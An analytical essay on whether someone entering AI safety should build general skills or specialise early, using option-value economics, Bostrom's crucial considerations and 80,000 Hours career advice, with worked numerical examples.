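# General skills or early specialisation when it is unclear which AI safety work will matter

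## General skills, specialised skills and option value

A mathematics graduate who wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI has two job offers, each for two years. One is a research post on a narrow agenda in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. The other is a job managing a few people, writing a great deal and analysing data at an ordinary growing company. The research post leads straight to work that may matter a lot or very little. The company job contributes nothing to AI safety for two years, but almost any organisation in the field could use the skills the graduate would learn there. Many people who worry about AI face a similar choice, and the answer depends on how valuable it is to be able to decide later.

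AI safety work falls roughly into technical research, policy and operations. Technical researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Policy specialists draft laws and standards, advise officials and work on agreements between states. Operations staff hire people, raise money and keep the organisations running. Nobody knows how useful any of this work will be. The worst harms it aims to prevent have not happened, so researchers cannot check their methods against them. A technique that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. A policy specialist whose contacts all work at AI companies loses much of their influence if governments start to make the important decisions.

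### Kinds of skill

Either job would add to the graduate's career capital. The definition in 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* covers anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later: skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and "runway", meaning how long the person could live comfortably without an income. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work; the chapter belongs to the 2026 edition of its guide.)

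General skills, such as managing people, writing clearly, analysing data or running a project, are useful across many kinds of work. Specialised skills are knowledge, methods and contacts that are worth much more in one research agenda, institution or policy area than elsewhere. Most skills lie somewhere between the two. *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, a chapter in an earlier edition of the 80,000 Hours guide, similarly classes management as "transferable" career capital and knowledge of malaria or information security as "specialist". It also recommends both management and information security for the good backup options they provide. Information security provides these options despite being specialist because banks and hospitals need it as much as AI companies do, although an expert in it cannot easily become a diplomat.

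Economists have a stricter notion of flexibility. In *Quasi-Option Value*, a survey of decisions that are hard to undo, Graham-Tomasi (1993) reports a definition by Jones and Ostroy in which one position is more flexible than another if, at any given cost, it allows a move to every new position the other does, and possibly more. By this definition, the company job is not more flexible than the research post, because it makes management and operations jobs easier to move into, while two years of interpretability would do more to ease a move into other technical agendas. General skills are useful in more places, but a person still has to consider which places those are.

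Bilal Chughtai, for example, took the general route. According to 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, he left a doctorate in cosmology after one week because he concluded that he could more directly enter most of the roles it would open. He took a job that would improve his programming, studied machine learning on the side and, after a series of fellowships, joined Google DeepMind to work on interpretability. This is one success, chosen by an organisation that gives this kind of advice, and it does not show how many people tried the same route and failed.

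A generalist role, such as operations lead, programme manager or chief of staff, can teach mostly specialised knowledge. A chief of staff at a policy institute may spend years learning how its funders think and which officials reply to email, and most of that knowledge is useless elsewhere. An interpretability researcher who writes papers and supervises juniors, by contrast, gets steady practice in writing and management, which are general skills. 80,000 Hours recommends small, growing organisations as places to acquire a generalist skill set, but adds in a note that jobs there are more likely to involve unique context, which is specialised knowledge. So the graduate should compare the two posts by what each would teach rather than by title.

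### Crucial considerations

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a walker in a forest with a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. While working out the exact bearing and how much water to pour away without running short, the walker sees that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle may be pointing anywhere, so all the earlier reasoning about the bearing is useless.

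Bostrom calls a discovery of this sort a crucial consideration, meaning an argument or fact that, if accepted, would change the direction of one's efforts and not just their details. For people who judge plans by their expected results, he defines it more precisely as one that "radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal". If the graduate learned that an interpretability method needs twice as much computing power as expected, it would be an ordinary consideration. A convincing argument that interpretability mostly helps companies build stronger models sooner would be a crucial one, because understanding the insides of models might then be a subgoal with little or negative value.

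A reversal is a change after which a line of work once thought promising is worth much less than an alternative. Crucial considerations can cause one, and so can events such as a government taking over decisions that companies used to make. How often reversals happen is a historical question, but Bostrom gives a reason to expect crucial considerations in this kind of work. Billions of people have tried to lead good ordinary lives and have had plenty of feedback on what works, whereas people trying to improve the far future have had almost none.

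He also points out that crucial considerations can come in a series and pull in opposite directions. He calls such a series a deliberation ladder. One of his ladders is about whether to fund nanotechnology. We should fund it for its benefits. But it could produce terrible weapons, so we should not. But irresponsible people will develop it if responsible people hold back, so we should. But the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare. He adds several more rungs and sees no reason to think that the ladder ends there. The arguments may never settle, which is a problem both for people who plan to wait until they do and for specialists who retrain at every rung.

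Bostrom tentatively advises avoiding hasty acts (especially irrevocable ones), shifting one's estimates less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, and building up capacity instead of pursuing very specific goals. By capacity he means civilisation's ability to deliberate wisely, not an individual's general skills, and another of his examples suggests that such skills can do harm. A secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list, and everyone there works a little more efficiently. He suggests that the main effect might be to speed up AI, and that the secretary may have made the world worse. General competence adds to whatever an employer is already doing, so a person who has it is no better protected against crucial considerations about whom to help.

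### What it is worth to choose later

Economists first worked out the value of this kind of flexibility for a different problem: whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody can undo the development. Option value is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning more, compared with committing now. For two options A and B it is

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The first term is what a person gets, on average, by learning how things stand and then taking the better option. The second is what the person gets by taking, now, the option with the better average.

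Suppose there are only two possible worlds. In world 1, which has a probability of 0.6, interpretability research is worth 10 (in arbitrary units) and policy work in government is worth nothing. In world 2, which has a probability of 0.4, policy work is worth 10 and interpretability research is worth nothing.

| Plan | World 1 (probability 0.6) | World 2 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
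| Commit to A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Commit to B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Learn, then choose | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best commitment yields 6 and choosing after learning yields 10, so option value is 4 before subtracting any losses from waiting. All of it comes from world 2, because in world 1 the person who waited does A, as does the person who committed. Option value would fall to 1 if the probability of world 1 rose to 0.9, and it is highest, at 5, when the two worlds are equally likely.

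Option value is never negative. In each world, the better of A and B is at least as good as either option, so its average across worlds is at least as high as the average of A or of B. Fisher (1997) proves this for the land problem in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. He admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had used the average of the future benefits in their calculations, which amounts to assuming that nobody will learn anything before the next decision.

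Option value can be zero even when a great deal is uncertain. Suppose interpretability is worth 10 in world 1 and 3 in world 2, while policy work is worth 2 in both. The value of interpretability varies widely, but it is the better choice in either world, so learning which world is real would not change the decision. Uncertainty about the future of AI is therefore a reason to stay flexible only if it could change which option is best.

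Option value is also separate from risk aversion, which is a willingness to accept a lower average in return for less spread. The 10 and the 6 in the table are both averages, so someone who cares only about expected results prefers the 10. A job C that is worth 5 in both worlds shows the difference. A risk-averse person might take C over A, giving up one unit on average for certainty. C is a hedge, a choice that does better than the main plan when the main plan fails (5 instead of 0 in world 2), but it has no option value because taking it teaches nothing and opens no later choice.

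The two ideas have shared a name for decades. Graham-Tomasi traces "option value" to Burton Weisbrod, who introduced it in 1964 as an extra value people place on keeping a good available; later research found that it derives from risk aversion. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher derived a different quantity, which they called quasi-option value, for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk but expects to learn. This is the quantity in the formula above. The distinction matters because many people in AI safety try to maximise their expected effect on the world and treat their own career risk as secondary. They have reason to acquire general skills if doing so will help them choose better later, but not just because general skills are safer.

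### Three conditions

Whether flexibility is worthwhile depends on what waiting brings. Fisher points out that the freedom to postpone a decision is valuable only because the decision-maker learns in the meantime, and that the news is valuable only because the decision-maker can still act on it. The OECD's treatment of cost-benefit analysis likewise requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. In a career, irreversibility is a matter of degree. If an interpretability researcher could become an equally good policy specialist overnight, the graduate could commit to A today, switch on hearing the news, and get the full 10 without waiting. In practice, switching takes time and lowers the quality of people's work, and fuller models account for this. Flexibility is therefore worthwhile for the graduate if news arrives in time, if the graduate can act on it, and if the gain exceeds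 what is lost by waiting.

Information has no value if it arrives after the important decisions about AI, and it may be unreliable even if it arrives earlier. Suppose that after two years the graduate has only a hint about which world is the true one, and the hint is right 80 per cent of the time. Following it yields 8, so option value drops from 4 to 2. If the hint is right only 60 per cent of the time, it has no value, because betting on A from the start would have done as well.

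Acting on the news is harder than the table implies. "Learn, then choose" yields 10 only if someone fresh from the company job can do interpretability, or policy, as well as a person who has already spent two years on it, which is a generous assumption. If the late start means doing the work only 60 per cent as well, the expected value falls to 6 and the advantage disappears. 80,000 Hours also warns that people who postpone useful work may give up on it altogether, and mentions informal polls which suggest that the yearly risk might be quite high. Informal polls are weak evidence, but the risk does reduce the value of waiting.

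Waiting also means forgoing the work the graduate would have done in the meantime. Suppose two years of interpretability research would produce results worth 5 in either world, on top of what follows. Committing now then yields 5 + 6 = 11 and waiting still yields 10, so the graduate should take the research post even though option value is still 4. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The two differ here because the prospect of news is worth nothing to a person who would commit regardless. He also found that some of his conclusions need changing when the choice is one of degree instead of all or nothing. Career choices are usually matters of degree. Chughtai, for example, studied machine learning while he held a programming job.

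Training also makes people more productive, a benefit that is often confused with option value. 80,000 Hours calculates that a person with only five years to be useful can still gain by spending one of them on becoming 30 per cent more productive for the other four. Four years at 1.3 times the usual output produce 5.2 years' worth of work, compared with 5 without the training. The break-even point is a 25 per cent increase in productivity. This gain would be just as large if the graduate knew for certain which AI safety work would matter.

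People who judge these conditions differently fall into three camps. Some want the graduate to build general skills first because the best options change unpredictably, as 80,000 Hours' *Why and how to keep your options open* argued early on. Others want the graduate to specialise now because they think the most valuable jobs require it and time may be short. An older version of 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, which the organisation stopped updating in 2023, argued that the rewards of specialising often justify the downsides. Still others want different people to specialise in different things, so that the field is ready for a reversal even though few of its members are.

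## The case for building general skills first

People who would send the mathematics graduate to the ordinary company usually rely on three premises:

1. The best options for doing good change, and nobody can predict how.
2. General skills are useful in most of the options that might turn out best.
3. A person's early work is worth little beside what the same person can do later.

If all of this is true, the graduate loses little by spending two years away from AI safety and comes back better prepared for whatever work is needed by then. The argument depends on every premise. If people could predict the best options, the graduate could train for those directly, and if early work were valuable, two years of it would be a lot to give up for flexibility.

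### How much better the next option might be

80,000 Hours set out the argument in *Why and how to keep your options open*, from about 2014. Some of its reasons apply to everyone. People find out what suits them, their preferences change, and occupations come and go. Forty years earlier, telephone operator and travel agent had looked like safe choices, and few people foresaw software engineering. Other reasons apply to people who want to make a difference. Old problems get solved, new ones appear, and researchers get better at telling which matter most.

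80,000 Hours' earlier article *How important is keeping your options open?* gives the example of someone retiring after 50 years of work, who started out when nuclear war was the big issue and hardly anyone was worrying about AIDS or climate change. New priorities do appear, but nuclear weapons still existed at the end of those 50 years, and someone who had specialised in arms control would have had useful work throughout.

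To show how much flexibility could matter, 80,000 Hours did a simple calculation. A person produces one unit of impact every five years, which makes 8 units in a career of 40 years. If an option twice as good turns up after five years and the person can take it, the total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 15. If the best option doubles in value every five years and the person switches every time, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 255. The same rules produce much smaller differences in shorter careers:

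| Years of work | No switch | One switch, to an option twice as good | A doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 40 | 8 | 15 | 255 |

Half of the 255 units come from the last five years, in a job 128 times as good as the first. Flexibility adds only one unit over ten years of work and nothing over five. Anyone who expects AI to transform the world within a decade therefore cannot count on the gains in the bottom row.

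The calculation also assumes that the flexible person produces as much in the first five years as the one who has committed. This assumption matters less in a long career. Someone who spent the first five years purely on training, produced nothing, and then took the option that was twice as good would still produce 14 units over 40 years, compared with 8 for the person who committed at the start. Over ten years, each would produce 2 units.

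A less visible assumption is that a person who commits can never switch. If a specialist could instead retrain when the better option arrives, losing five years of output, their 40-year total would be 1 + 0 + 12 = 13, and staying flexible would be worth 2 extra units instead of 7.

The argument also depends on better options continuing to appear. The evidence for this was a poll in which 80,000 Hours asked several people who researched charitable priorities how much more effective they expected the top recommendation of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to be in two years. They answered 50 to 300 per cent, and several expected gains of that order to continue for much longer. 80,000 Hours concluded that a person who could switch causes might have six times as much impact over the next ten years as one who could not. Doubling every two years gives about that ratio (31 units against 5), while growth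 of 50 per cent every two years, the bottom of the range, gives about 2.6. The figure of 255 is based on a doubling every five years, which is slower than either, so it is cautious by the standard of the poll.

But the people who answered were making forecasts, 80,000 Hours expected them to be biased, and the question was about money. A donor can switch to a better charity overnight, but changing careers takes longer. 80,000 Hours admitted that similar gains for careers were uncertain. Hardly anyone had studied the impact of different careers, so progress might be easy, but jobs are harder to evaluate than donations. The calculation shows how quickly gains would add up if options kept improving, but it gives little reason to believe they will. 80,000 Hours later favoured more targeted preparation.

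### What carries over from other jobs

Richard Ngo, who was working in AI safety at the time, made a fuller case in *The career and the community* (2019). His readers were effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, many of whom are concerned about AI. He thought too many new graduates among them wanted jobs at the movement's own organisations, partly because those jobs carried high status. He advised most of them to build career capital elsewhere for the first few years, and perhaps longer. He pointed out the assumptions his argument relied on most, said he had not thoroughly justified them and invited readers to disagree.

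One assumption is that people can learn the most important skills in a range of positions and use them in later ones. Ngo thought that experience of leading one team helps with leading most other teams, and that a doctorate matters more for learning how to do good research in a field than for expertise on a particular topic. The claim about management is plausible for any kind of organisation, but the claim about doctorates is narrower because it concerns research within one field. A doctorate in machine learning might prepare someone for several technical agendas but do little for a career in policy.

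Ngo also assumed that influence often depends as much on contacts and credentials as on skill. He was excited about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, largely because its team had excellent networks and credentials, general competence and familiarity with how US politics works. The familiarity with politics is specialised career capital, and much of the network probably is too. Someone who had spent the same years managing people at a software company would have neither.

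Ngo guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become worth more to an organisation than their salary and supervision cost, but he called this guess very uninformed. He also thought it plausible, though he was very uncertain, that people who first gained experience elsewhere would often be more than ten times as valuable when they came back.

The current 80,000 Hours career guide provides better evidence on this point. Average earnings peak in people's forties or fifties, at more than double their level at 25. Expert researchers and artists at their peak produce several times as many important works a year as they did at 25, and the average founder of a software startup is 40. The guide also describes Kate, who joined a nonprofit straight from university and soon found that she could not advance. She went back to the corporate sector for several years and thinks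 she would have done better to start there.

All of this supports investing in oneself, but not in general skills in particular. A chemist who peaks at around 40 has usually spent some 15 years learning chemistry, and that specialised knowledge may account for much of the improvement. The peak age also varies widely by field. 80,000 Hours puts it at around 30 in pure mathematics and theoretical physics and at around 50 in philosophy and medicine, while the average chief executive of a large American company is 55. A graduate with a talent for running organisations therefore has plenty of time, but for one with a talent for theory, the years just after university may be among the best, and a job in management would take up those years.

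Ngo also believed that for most skills, almost all of the best mentors were outside the effective altruism community. On this view, a future researcher should look for a professor who supervises well, and a future operations lead might join a startup under a successful entrepreneur. This point was stronger in 2019 than it is now. In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, Topaz, agucova and Bates (2026) count over 20 research fellowships launched by the field, which they expected to take 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. These numbers don't measure the quality of supervision, but people who want to learn safety research no longer have to look outside the field to find a supervisor. Ngo may still be right about mentors for management.

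He did see advantages in starting inside the field. People there learn exactly the skills the work requires, find out sooner if they misjudged which skills those are, and are less likely to lose motivation. He also warned that many people keep building career capital and never use it.

Ngo's example of an unpredictable change was that politics had become a recommended career for effective altruists, which it had not been a few years before. Those who had already gone into politics had a head start when the advice changed. But their advantage came from specialising in something unfashionable, and a person with only general skills would have had to start from the bottom like everyone else.

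### Choosing an aptitude instead of a destination

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave similar advice in 2021 for a different reason. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he said that most people are wrong about where their careers will be in ten years. He therefore recommended choosing an aptitude, meaning a kind of work one might become very good at, rather than aiming for a particular role at a particular kind of organisation. He made an exception for careers with a fixed progression that people must start early.

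Karnofsky imagined two project managers. One hopes to learn the skills for a project management job at an effective altruist organisation, and the other only wants to find out whether the work is a good fit and get better at it. Twenty years later, effective altruist organisations have all the project managers they need, but an unforeseen job, perhaps at an AI company, requires a good manager. The first manager's plan has failed, and the second was right to focus on fit and skill.

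The story is a weaker argument for general skills than it seems, because both people have spent 20 years managing projects and either could take the new job. The only difference is that the second person would have noticed and moved on if the work had been a bad fit. Karnofsky makes a better argument about feedback. Colleagues and promotions can show within a year or so whether someone is good at management, even if those colleagues don't share the person's views about AI. Nobody can tell that soon whether a research agenda will reduce the risks from AI.

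He also thinks that how good people are at their work usually matters about as much as any difference they could predict between causes, and often more. Employers strongly prefer exceptional people to very good ones, and very good people to adequate ones. Excellence also brings contacts. AI companies look for impressive people to sit on their boards, and many of those people spent most of their careers outside AI.

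Building general skills is compatible with specialising. In the essay that led to the interview, Karnofsky called specialisation powerful, advised against building several aptitudes at once early in a career, and wrote that it generally takes a long time to become good enough to be in demand. He wants people to specialise in a kind of work and stay flexible about where they do it. By that standard, the interpretability post might suit the graduate very well, provided it teaches how to do research and not just one technique.

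The plan also depends on a willingness to change jobs when the time comes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said it is hard for a successful, comfortable person to take a large pay cut, and perhaps move house, to join some odd organisation that suddenly needs help. He thought they would probably need savings, contacts in the field and mental preparation. One reader of his essay wrote six months later that it had probably made their plans worse, because it suggested they could carry on with life more or less as normal.

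Another reader objected that in new areas much of the best work comes from short, intense efforts. The reader's examples were amateurs, who had produced some of the better short-term forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic, and AI safety, where fairly junior people seemed to be doing much of the most important research. Karnofsky agreed that people can succeed with far less preparation where a problem is neglected, often because it is new, and gave the AI safety research of the time as an example. This is a large concession for the graduate's decision, because if newcomers can reach the front of a young agenda quickly, years of general preparation add little there, and a specialist whose agenda fails could move to the next almost as quickly.

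Karnofsky doubted that the same would hold at the most important moments. He expected the best opportunities then to go to people who are high up in AI companies and governments, can run large projects, have big audiences or networks, or have spent many years working with large AI models or studying the main risks. Some of these advantages come from general skills, but others, such as many years of work with large AI models, do not. Unlike the company job, the research post would begin to provide that experience.

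### Are generalists what the field lacks?

In 2026 Topaz and colleagues argued that AI safety organisations find it hardest to hire for generalist roles. They had run training programmes for two years, done some hiring and talked to about 30 senior people over six months. They wrote that research vacancies at many organisations attract dozens of qualified applicants, whereas other vacancies often draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. They counted roughly seven fellowships for people outside research, with around 300 fellows in 2026. Their claim was that generalists are scarcer than researchers, not that they matter more, though they thought it plausible that AI will take over safety research sooner than most other work.

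The seven fellowships, which Topaz and colleagues list in a note, serve journalists, communicators, entrepreneurs, policy specialists and organisers of university groups. None is mainly for programme managers or chiefs of staff, so the lack of training for those jobs is worse than the figure of 300 implies. The figures about applicants are much less reliable because they come from the writers' experience and from anecdotes about organisations they chose not to name. The post that gives these figures also announced a new residency for generalists.

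Other reports from the same year cast doubt on a simple shortage of able people. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who run organisations or find staff for them. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects job. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready for the next stage, yet positions stayed open for months. Five people on the hiring side described questions that tested familiarity with the community more than professional competence, such as which events a candidate had attended. However, one organisation found that candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the 18 professionals had responded to an earlier article on the subject, so they may be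 unusually frustrated, but the way organisations choose candidates probably causes part of the shortage.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026), a web designer, describes spending six months trying to move into the field. Advisers kept telling her that it needed her skills. She had nearly finished two voluntary projects for AI safety organisations and had some promising leads, but no paid contract. One reader commented that if demand for generalists were really so great, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job, and that people should at least specify that the shortage is of highly skilled generalists.

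Employers want more than skill. Topaz and colleagues mention general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety as core requirements. For finance, law and human resources, they think hiring experienced professionals who know nothing about AI safety is usually enough. But for programme management and similar jobs, they think detailed knowledge of the field matters more than professional expertise, because the work includes spotting opportunities that an outsider would miss.

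Readers of the post disagreed about how hard such knowledge is to acquire. One, whose experience was mostly with educational programmes, had struggled with hires from outside the field because context mattered a lot. Another, who did this kind of work at a think tank covering dozens of issues, thought that a really good manager could learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, and that management is much harder to teach. One of the post's writers replied that programme managers at small organisations make strategic decisions almost every week, that newcomers tend to get them wrong, and that learning enough can take months and often fails.

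If a manager can learn enough about AI safety in two or three weeks, the shortage of managers is a good reason to take the company job. If it takes months of immersion, the field is short of people who have both management skills and knowledge of AI safety, and the company job teaches only management. Knowing who works on what, which approaches look promising and what funders will pay for is specialised knowledge, but many organisations in the field can use it, so it would still be useful if any single research agenda failed. It would lose more of its value if power shifted to governments.

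The shortage is therefore at least as good a reason to choose a different specialism, somewhat more flexible than interpretability, as it is to build general skills. To benefit from the shortage, the graduate would have to study AI safety seriously alongside the company job, or volunteer in the field as Marais did. The graduate would also be betting that the shortage will last another two years, although the case for general skills assumes that nobody can predict such things. About 1,500 people applied for the new residency's 15 to 30 places.

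## The case for specialising now

People who favour the research post for the mathematics graduate believe that the most valuable jobs the graduate could eventually hold in AI safety need specialised knowledge, which takes years to acquire. They also believe that some of the problems are urgent, so two years spent elsewhere could be a large share of the time in which work on them would help. And they expect specialised work to teach general skills too, which would mean that the graduate gives up less flexibility than it seems.

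If specialised knowledge were quick to acquire, the graduate could take the company job first and specialise later without losing much. A two-year delay would also do little harm if nothing were urgent. The premise about general skills matters most to someone who doubts the agenda, because the graduate would still have those skills if the agenda failed.

The evidence that specialised knowledge takes years is clearest for senior research jobs. According to *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, is slow and difficult to build, and newcomers often do well to borrow ideas from senior researchers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes a doctorate from one of the top ten machine learning programmes as the route to leading research. 80,000 Hours notes elsewhere that the median American doctorate takes 5.7 years.

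The evidence on general skills is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety*, a review of jobs that develop talent and infrastructure for the field, says these jobs build social and entrepreneurial skills of lasting value but relatively weak career capital outside AI safety. For example, someone could learn to run a training programme well, but employers outside the field may not have heard of the programme.

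### What 80,000 Hours concluded about consulting

Management consultants advise large organisations on how to run themselves, and new graduates in the job see several industries in a few years. 80,000 Hours' *New in-depth profile on management consulting* suggested consulting for people with strong academic records who were unsure about their long-term plans and wanted to try a variety of businesses.

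By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours thought readers had taken such advice too far. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) listed as a mistake that some engaged readers were concentrating on consulting, software engineering and technology startups. The staff thought these were rarely the best early jobs for people focused on the organisation's top problem areas. They wrote that career capital specific to those areas is usually more useful there than flexible career capital, and that people can build it in jobs that do good straight away. Getting committed people to work soon had also become more valuable in some areas, which weakened the case for long preparation. They made an exception for people who were very uncertain about what to aim for.

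That exception doesn't apply just because the graduate doesn't know which AI safety work will matter. The graduate is choosing between lines of work within AI safety, and two years of interpretability would teach more about the alternatives than two years of advising banks.

80,000 Hours later gave a fuller explanation in *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths*. It compares strategy consulting, which the organisation considered the best prestigious corporate job for career capital, with a job at a good nonprofit in a top problem area. Many people think such nonprofit jobs build the least career capital of the direct routes into priority paths, so if they could compete with consulting, the other direct routes probably could too.

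Consulting improves communication, problem-solving and general professionalism, and consultancies have large training budgets. But junior management consultants usually don't manage anyone for some years, while junior staff at a nonprofit often supervise volunteers or freelancers early on. Consultants also learn operations by improving the systems of large companies, whereas most organisations that 80,000 Hours recommended were research institutes or nonprofits with fewer than 50 employees, which needed people to set systems up.

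Consulting also provides less relevant contacts. Consultants mostly meet other consultants and people in their clients' industries, and some whom 80,000 Hours knew had become knowledgeable about sewage companies or the IT systems of Japanese banks. At the nonprofit, more of the people they met would be experts on the problem, future collaborators or mentors. A job at McKinsey is good evidence of intelligence and diligence, but anyone who can get one can probably show those qualities already. A year at a research centre for AI governance might impress employers in AI policy more. Consulting was clearly better only for savings, and even then people often saved less than they had hoped because their colleagues spent so much. 80,000 Hours estimated at least a 65 per cent chance that someone with an offer from a top consultancy could find a better option by searching more widely.

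Much of this doesn't apply to the graduate's company job, which involves managing people from the start at a growing company. The alternatives that 80,000 Hours preferred to consulting include promising startups and small, fast-growing organisations in any sector, ideally in a relevant area such as AI. So the comparison is evidence against consulting as a way to acquire general skills, and only its points about contacts and relevant knowledge count against the company job.

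The organisation gave five reasons for becoming less positive about consulting. It had come to favour policy and research jobs in niche areas, for which corporate work is not the best preparation. It thought less of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate. As it followed more careers, it saw that corporate jobs sped them up less than it had expected. It had realised that people learn most from trying the paths that could be best for them in the long run. Finally, it valued the flexibility of corporate jobs less, partly because it was more confident about which problems matter most, had found that other jobs also have good backup options, saw less point in keeping earning to give open, and thought that specialising is more useful for people who work as part of a community.

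Only the greater confidence about which problems matter most is a reason to think the future has become easier to predict. If other jobs also have good backup options, flexibility is still valuable, but people can get it without becoming consultants. Even confidence that AI is a top problem does not help anyone choose between interpretability and policy work.

The closest thing to data comes from 80,000 Hours, which over seven years saw a number of people it had advised take prestigious corporate jobs and then return to projects that aimed to do good. Most of them did not seem to have more useful skills or higher positions than people who had worked on such projects throughout. Some of those who had done so throughout had raised millions of dollars for charity, founded new fields or attended Y Combinator, a programme for startups. Lewis Bollard, who worked at the consultancy Bain for a year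 before becoming a grantmaker, told the organisation that he had mainly learned about particular business sectors, though he thought consulting could teach useful skills to people who want to manage nonprofits. 80,000 Hours added that those who took corporate jobs were not obviously worse off either.

This is weak evidence, because it includes no figures and has no control group. People chose their own routes, and those who went straight into direct work may have been more committed, or luckier with their first job offers, and might have done just as well after a spell in consulting. They also had more years to raise money and start things. But the comparison leaves out anyone who took a corporate job and never came back, which makes the corporate route look better than it was.

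The people judging these careers had also given the advice. Their verdict is more credible because it went against their own earlier recommendation, but they had chosen nonprofit work themselves, which may have biased them. The organisation had also misjudged its effect on people's careers before. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, followed up with some of the people whose careers the organisation believed it had changed most. Cotra estimated that the organisation's 2018 evaluation had overstated its effect on the careers it tracked by a factor of two. Judging how much advice changes careers is different from judging which careers are best, but both required staff to guess what people would have done otherwise.

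### How narrow early training should be

An 80,000 Hours adviser defended the new position in a reply to Ngo's *The career and the community*. The adviser accepted that contacts and credentials matter as much as specific skills, but thought they were most useful when relevant to the problem. The adviser gave the example of Jason Matheny, who founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the think tank Ngo had praised. Matheny's contacts and credentials were in national security, intelligence and technology policy. The adviser argued that a career in consulting or corporate law would have brought Matheny general prestige, but would not have enabled him to found the think tank.

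The adviser suggested comparing two jobs by asking which would leave a person further ahead in their intended line of work after five to ten years. General training followed by a switch sometimes leaves people further ahead, but in the adviser's experience narrow training does so more often.

Ngo answered that they disagreed less than it seemed, because he was not recommending consulting for everyone. He thought a job at a top think tank, which the adviser had recommended, was a great first step. But there are few such jobs and new graduates seldom get them, so most people face a harder choice between general and narrow training. His main worry was that the movement had fitted its advice too closely to whichever jobs looked important at the time. He thought that if it had been more modest five years earlier, it would have had more people in fields that later became priorities, such as politics.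 He had no strong opinion on whether the benefits would have outweighed the drawbacks.

The graduate already has a good narrow offer, so Ngo's point about scarce jobs does not apply. His worry about fashion still applies, and the adviser's test makes it more pressing, because nobody can use the test without knowing which line of work to aim for.

A defender of 80,000 Hours' advice to target narrow skills argued that people who choose a slightly wrong target will still be close to a good one. If AI policy became crowded, someone trained in it could move to another area of technology policy. The defender was replying to a critic who asked how people could target narrow skills five to ten years ahead, when the shortages would surely be different by then. The critic worried that someone who trained for years to run operations at an effective altruist organisation might find the field full and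 have to settle for an ordinary business or a less effective charity.

The history of the advice gives some support to both early specialisation and general skills. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, told its podcast in 2026 that the organisation had made a small call for people to work on AI around 2015 or 2016. According to 80,000 Hours, those who followed it are now often very senior in nonprofits, safety research teams or governments. They joined a tiny field that then grew enormously, and Todd did not say how many had dropped out, but they picked the right problem ten years ahead. Picking skills has been harder. In 2017, the organisation thought its readers overrated several options, including software engineering, yet it has since told strong software engineers that they could apply for some AI safety research jobs right away, even without a background in machine learning.

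In *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd says the decision depends on how far ahead a specialist would be if today's priorities still held, how far behind if a new one replaced them, how likely each case is and how much better the new priority would be. Suppose the graduate's work would be worth 10 with specialisation and 6 without it if interpretability still matters, but 2 with specialisation and 5 without it if interpretability does not. Specialising is then the better bet if the chance that interpretability still matters is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

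Todd thought that many of the best careers eventually need specialised career capital and that the gains from it are fairly large. But he advised people who were unsure to build transferable career capital first, since they could specialise later, and he worried that 80,000 Hours had leaned too far towards specialising. He also liked specialisms with good backup options, which reduce the loss if priorities change.

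### Learning by doing the work

That calculation leaves out what the graduate would learn by working on interpretability. They would find out whether the problem is tractable and whether they are good at the work, so they could do more than guess at the chance that it will still matter. 80,000 Hours used this argument against consulting. Consultants try out several industries and a range of skills, but unless they plan to stay in consulting, they don't try a job they might want for the long term. Their 60-hour weeks also leave little time to look into other options.

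If this is right, option value can favour the specialised job. Take the earlier example, with a 0.6 chance that interpretability is worth 10 and a 0.4 chance that policy work is, but suppose that only people inside the field find out which. After two years at the company, the graduate would still have to bet on interpretability, for an expected value of 6. A graduate who took the research post could switch to policy if necessary and would do that work 60 per cent as well as a specialist, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4.

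The graduate can probably discover a talent for interpretability only by trying it, but anyone can read that a method has failed on the latest models or that governments have taken over decisions from companies. In the research post, the graduate would quickly learn whether they suit the work, but would learn much more slowly, and with less certainty, whether the work matters.

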